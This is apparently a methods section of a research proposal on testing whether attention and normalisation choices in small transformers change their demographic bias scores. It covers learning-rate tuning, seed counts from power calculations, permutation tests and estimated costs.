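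It is unclear whether matched runs of different architectures have correlated results. Ganesh and colleagues found that runs with the same data order had similar group gaps, but they studied a small network and kept its architecture fixed. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating runs of different architectures as unpaired, with a correlation of zero. This assumption is cautious unless the true correlation is negative. The calculations below therefore assume no benefit from matching.

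The training objective is easy to overlook even in a careful study. ModernBERT's developers reported that their bidirectional model outperformed DeBERTaV3, an older design, but they did not disclose its training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained a French ModernBERT with the data and tokeniser of CamemBERTaV2, a French DeBERTaV3 model. The French ModernBERT did worse than CamemBERTaV2 on every task, including question answering, where it scored 81.3 against 83.0.

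This comparison shows why shared data matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. ModernBERT was trained to fill in hidden tokens, while CamemBERTaV2 was trained to detect tokens that another model had replaced. ModernBERT also made about three passes over the data, compared with one for CamemBERTaV2. Antoun and colleagues averaged over five fine-tuning seeds but pretrained each model only once, so their error bars don't include variation from pretraining.

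### Why parameters, compute and loss cannot all match

The models in the proposed experiment have almost the same number of parameters. LayerNorm's shift adds about 50,000 parameters to a model with roughly 400 million. Sparsemax adds none, but it must find a threshold for every row of attention scores, so it needs slightly more computation.

With other changes of architecture, a comparison can match parameters or compute, but not both. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of changes to a transformer and tried to hold one or the other constant. Their standard model had 223 million parameters and used 11.1 trillion operations. The Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly, had 84 million parameters and used 40 trillion operations. Enlarging it to match the standard model's parameter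 count would have widened the gap in compute.

Even when parameters and compute both match, the loss usually doesn't. Narang and colleagues' 6-layer and 24-layer models matched on both, but their final losses were 1.857 and 1.843. To bring the losses together, someone would have to train the 6-layer model for longer, and the compute would no longer match. The right choice depends on the question:

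| What to match | Question |
|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | What happens to bias if an engineer swaps one component and keeps the rest of the recipe? |
| Compute | Which design is more biased for a given training budget? |
| Loss on ordinary text | Do the designs differ in bias when they predict text equally well? |

The first of these suits the main comparison, since the four designs already match on parameters and tokens. A second comparison at equal loss is necessary because bias scores rise as a model learns, and changing the normalisation alone may affect how fast it learns. Over five short runs each, Narang and colleagues' models averaged a loss of 2.167 with RMSNorm and 2.182 with LayerNorm, with standard deviations of only 0.008 and 0.005.

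An architecture that learns more slowly could also show a different bias profile. In Yahia and colleagues' results for Pythia 1B, the age score rose by 17.6 points between step 4,000 and the end of training, while the gender score fell by 0.6. If two architectures differed only in how far they had learned, the slower one would seem to have less age bias and nearly the same gender bias.

To match the losses, researchers could use an earlier checkpoint of the architecture that learns faster. But the learning rate normally falls towards zero by the end of training, which usually lowers the loss, and an earlier checkpoint is saved before this happens. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained each of their ModernBERT checkpoints on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. A much shorter phase would suit models trained on only 20 billion tokens.

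Models with similar loss can still differ in ability. One of Zhao and colleagues' models replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each attention weight independently of the others. Its loss was 2.4 percent above the standard model's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on ordinary tasks next to every bias score.

### Why each design needs its own learning rate

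Narang and colleagues used almost the same training settings for every design, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. Zhao and colleagues also used one recipe throughout, because tuning each design separately would introduce another difference between them. Keeping the settings fixed is a sensible way to find out whether a component improves an existing recipe.

Using the same learning rate for every design is especially risky when comparing bias. Suppose the shared rate suits softmax but is too high for sparsemax. The sparsemax models would learn less and probably have lower bias scores, and the researchers might conclude that sparse attention reduces bias. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu instead searched a wide range of learning rates for every design and trained each at its best two or three. His standard transformer with 8 billion parameters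 scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget, which suggests that a carelessly tuned baseline can create a sizeable false difference.

Researchers should try the same number of learning rates for each design, say four, and extend the range if the best rate lies at its edge. They should choose the rate by its loss on held-out text rather than by its bias score, because picking the lowest of several noisy scores favours the design with the noisiest scores. These tuning runs should use a seed that does not appear in the main experiment. A few extra runs at the second-best rate would show whether the result depends on the exact setting.

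Tuning does not always make an architecture competitive. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and none matched the standard model. A design that still predicts text badly after a fair search belongs in the comparison, but its bias scores should be interpreted alongside its loss.

### How many runs each design needs

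The number of runs depends on the seed variation and on the smallest difference worth detecting. *Statistical primer* gives the standard formula for comparing two averages:

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs of each design, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the designs. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), the two $z$-values are 1.960 and 0.842. The formula becomes

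$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The ten Pythia runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. With that much variation, detecting a 1-point difference between designs takes about 23 runs per design, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. For groups smaller than about 30, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation with the $t$-distribution, which raises the numbers to 24 and 7. The plan therefore has 12 runs of each of its four designs, so that comparisons between the two attention types or the two normalisation layers have 24 runs on each side.

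The same 48 runs are less sensitive to combined effects, such as sparsemax changing the bias score with LayerNorm but not with RMSNorm. To detect this, researchers must subtract sparsemax's effect with one from its effect with the other, which combines the noise from all four designs. The two effects would have to differ by about 2 points to be detected, and detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many runs.

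Individual categories need far more runs than the overall score:

| CrowS-Pairs score | Standard deviation across seeds | Runs to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.21 | 23 | 6 | under 5 |
| Gender | 1.31 | 27 | 7 | under 5 |
| Race | 2.25 | 80 | 20 | under 5 |
| Disability | 3.91 | 240 | 60 | 10 |
| Physical appearance | 5.91 | 549 | 138 | 22 |

If a study reports only the lowest and highest scores, their range gives a rough standard deviation. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, divide the range by a number that grows with the number of observations $m$:

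$$\sigma\approx\frac{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}{2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m-0.375}{m+0.25}\right)}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For ten runs, dividing the range of scores by about 3.1 estimates their standard deviation. The physical-appearance scores spanned 19.44 points, which gives a standard deviation of 6.3, close to the published 5.91. Using 6.3 instead of 5.91 raises the number of runs per design needed to detect a 2-point difference from 138 to about 155.

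Training that many models to study physical appearance would make little sense, because the category has only 72 sentence pairs and a 2-point difference amounts to fewer than two pairs. Writing more pairs would be cheaper and would probably also reduce the variation between seeds.

The estimate of 23 runs is uncertain because it comes from ten models. The standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 2.2 points, which would require about 10 to 75 runs. A team could train each design with six seeds, estimate the standard deviation without looking at the differences between designs, and then decide how many more runs to do.

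Using only three seeds is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues ran their standard model three times and most of the modified versions once. They called a gain significant if it exceeded two standard deviations, before correcting for the number of tests. But three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation that a single new run must differ from their average by about five standard deviations to reach the 5 percent level. The two gains that survived the correction were 4.5 and 3.2 standard deviations, both below that threshold. The larger gain came from Softpick, a form of attention that, like sparsemax, can give tokens zero weight. It has better support from a separate test with three runs of each model ($p=0.005$).

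Before training starts, the researchers also need a rule for which failed runs to exclude. Without its two unstable seeds, Pythia's standard deviation would be 0.73, and the required number of seeds would fall from 23 to 9. The rule could exclude runs with large spikes in training loss, but it must not depend on their bias scores. The number of failed runs in each design is also a result. One of Zhao and colleagues' designs, which mixed two placements of the normalisation layer, worked at 1.2 billion parameters but failed with all three seeds at 3 billion.

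### Testing for a difference in profile

In statistical terms, a difference in profile is an interaction between architecture and category: the effect of the design depends on which group the sentences describe. A permutation test can detect this without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. For the two attention types, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the nine category scores for each run, then subtract the run's own average from all nine. This removes the level. In the invented example from the first section, Model A becomes (0, 0, 0) and Model B becomes (−0.10, 0, 0.10).
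2. For each category $c$, average these adjusted scores over the softmax runs and over the sparsemax runs. Call the difference $d_c$.
3. Divide each difference by $s_c$, the standard deviation of that category's adjusted scores across all the runs. This stops the noisiest categories from dominating. Then add up the squares:

$$T=\sum_{c=1}^{9}\left(\frac{d_c}{s_c}\right)^2$$

4. Within each seed, either keep the labels "softmax" and "sparsemax" or swap them, and calculate $T$ again. Do this for every possible combination of swaps.
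5. The $p$-value is the share of combinations, including the original one, that give a $T$ at least as large as the original.

If the attention type makes no difference, the labels are interchangeable and the original $T$ should look like the values computed with swapped labels. Twelve seeds allow $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations of swaps, while three allow only eight. Because swapping every label leaves $T$ unchanged, the smallest possible $p$-value with three seeds is 2/8, or 0.25. A $p$-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

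The swaps apply to whole runs because the run is the unit the researchers repeat. The 1,677 answers from one model all depend on the same starting weights and data order. Shuffling the answers individually would treat them as independent, so a chance result from one run would count as 1,677 separate pieces of evidence.

This test has no simple power formula, but its power can be estimated by simulation with the ten Pythia runs. A researcher could draw two sets of runs from them, add 5 points to the disability score in one set, and count how often the test detects the change.

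If the profiles differ, the next step is to find the categories responsible. Nine separate tests would produce too many false positives without a correction such as Holm's method. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported instead of the chance of making any. In Zhao and colleagues' study, seven of the 19 modifications had a significant effect under Holm's method and 11 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

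The four main tests, which cover level and profile for both attention and normalisation, also need a correction for multiple comparisons. A threshold of 0.05/4 would raise the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point difference in level from 23 to 33. The researchers should name these four tests before training begins and label everything else as exploratory.

The permutation test supports claims about the benchmark's own sentences. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap is more suitable for claims about similar sentences outside the benchmark, since it resamples the sentences as well as the seeds. Each random draw should use the same sentences for both designs, because some sentences lead almost any model to give the stereotyped answer, and this cancels out much of their effect on the comparison.

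If two individual models disagree on 30 percent of pairs, it takes about 5,900 pairs to detect a 2-point difference that would hold for new sentences. The revised CrowS-Pairs contains less than a third of that number. Comparing averages over many runs takes fewer pairs, because some disagreements between individual models come from the random seed.

### Baselines and further measurements

Researchers should run the bias tests on every model before and after training, so that they can report the change as well as the final score. They could also report results with and without dividing by sentence length.

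An n-gram baseline shows how much of the bias profile comes from simple word counts. The researchers would train two-word and four-word models on the same tokens, use Kneser-Ney smoothing and count any remaining ties as half. If these models score highest in the same categories as the transformers, attention probably does not cause that ordering. Neutral sentences, such as "The gay man bought a lamp" and "The straight man bought a lamp", would help measure how much more probability a model assigns to one group's name when no stereotype is involved.

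Because benchmarks often disagree, the experiment should include StereoSet as well as CrowS-Pairs. BBQ is less suitable for models this small. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even after five worked examples. The average margin is a useful addition on both of the other benchmarks:

$$\text{average margin}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(S_i)-s(A_i)\big]$$

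Yahia and colleagues used this measure to study the models' internal activations. Unlike the bias score, it reflects the strength of each preference, although a few extreme pairs can dominate it.

Testing the models on a practical task would show whether differences in sentence scores affect what people experience. The researchers could fine-tune every model to detect toxic comments and compare how often it wrongly flags harmless comments about each group. Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed, so the researchers would need to train several classifiers from each model. Sellam and colleagues advise averaging the results of these classifiers before comparing designs. Five classifiers for each of 48 models would therefore provide 48 independent results, not 240, because classifiers built from the same model are not independent.

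Synthetic training text makes it easier to tell whether architecture causes a difference. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu compared architectures on artificial tasks that each required one skill, such as following a chain of links between items. He trained every architecture on identical sequences and tested several model sizes, difficulty levels and learning rates. Some differences were as large as 90 percent accuracy versus 5 percent. In ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, changing the random seed could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 points, enough to hide most differences between architectures.

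The same approach could work for bias. A researcher could write biographies of two invented groups in which 70 percent of the nurses belong to one group, then vary how often each group appears and how far the group's name is from the occupation in the text. The researcher would then know the exact correct probability. If one architecture gave a probability of 0.7 and another gave 0.9 for the same prompt, the second would be exaggerating the pattern in its data. Real benchmarks can't show this, because nobody knows what score a perfect model of the corpus would get.

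### Cost and transfer to larger models

Zhao and colleagues needed about 128 chip-hours to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens. A model a third of that size would take roughly 40. The 48 main runs and 16 trial runs for the learning rates would then take about 2,600 chip-hours. Allen-Zhu's figures imply a price of about $2.50 per chip-hour, or around $6,500 in total. Sparsemax could cost more, because the fastest attention software is written for softmax.

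Repeating runs is much more expensive with large models. One of Allen-Zhu's runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, cost roughly $100,000, so 48 such runs would cost nearly $5 million. He therefore repeated his large runs with different learning rates instead of different seeds. This tests whether a result holds across learning rates, but it does not measure how much the result varies between seeds.

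A pilot for the normalisation half could be much cheaper, because the ten Pythia 410M models already use softmax and LayerNorm. Van der Wal and colleagues released the packed training data for every seed and checkpoints from every thousand steps. A researcher could train ten RMSNorm versions on the same data for 10,000 steps, about 21 billion tokens, and compare them with Pythia's checkpoints from the same step. This would cost about $1,000 and could detect a difference of about 1.6 points if scores vary as much at that stage as at the end of training. It would also show how strongly the scores of matched runs correlate. Its main weakness is that Pythia's learning rate is already fixed.

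Small experiments can predict some effects of architecture in larger models. Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks, with models under 100 million parameters, suggested that transformers benefit from an added layer that mixes each token with the three before it. At 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, every transformer with these layers had higher average accuracy than every one without them when size and training length were equal. The gain had been hard to see in ordinary pretraining with 100 billion tokens, so a null result from a small experiment doesn't rule out an effect at a larger scale.

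Zhao and colleagues also retrained some of their designs with 3 billion parameters. As at 1.2 billion, seven scored above the standard model and two scored far below it. But the order of the seven changed, and three other designs failed to finish training. The agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were compared with the same run. If that run happened to score poorly, all seven would look better than they are.

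These studies measured ability, not demographic bias. Bias results may transfer less reliably to larger runs, since which design did better in Ghosal and colleagues' image tests depended on the amount of pretraining. The 48-run experiment is therefore worth repeating at a second model size, or with several times as much text, before training anything large. If sparsemax lowered the religion score in both cases, a few runs at a billion parameters could test that prediction without another search through nine categories.

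The software needs a similar check. Narang and colleagues found that many of the changes that helped came from the codebase they used for testing, and they recommended trying any new design in several unrelated codebases. A second team could repeat six seeds of each design with its own code, which would be enough to confirm a difference of about 2 points between the attention types.
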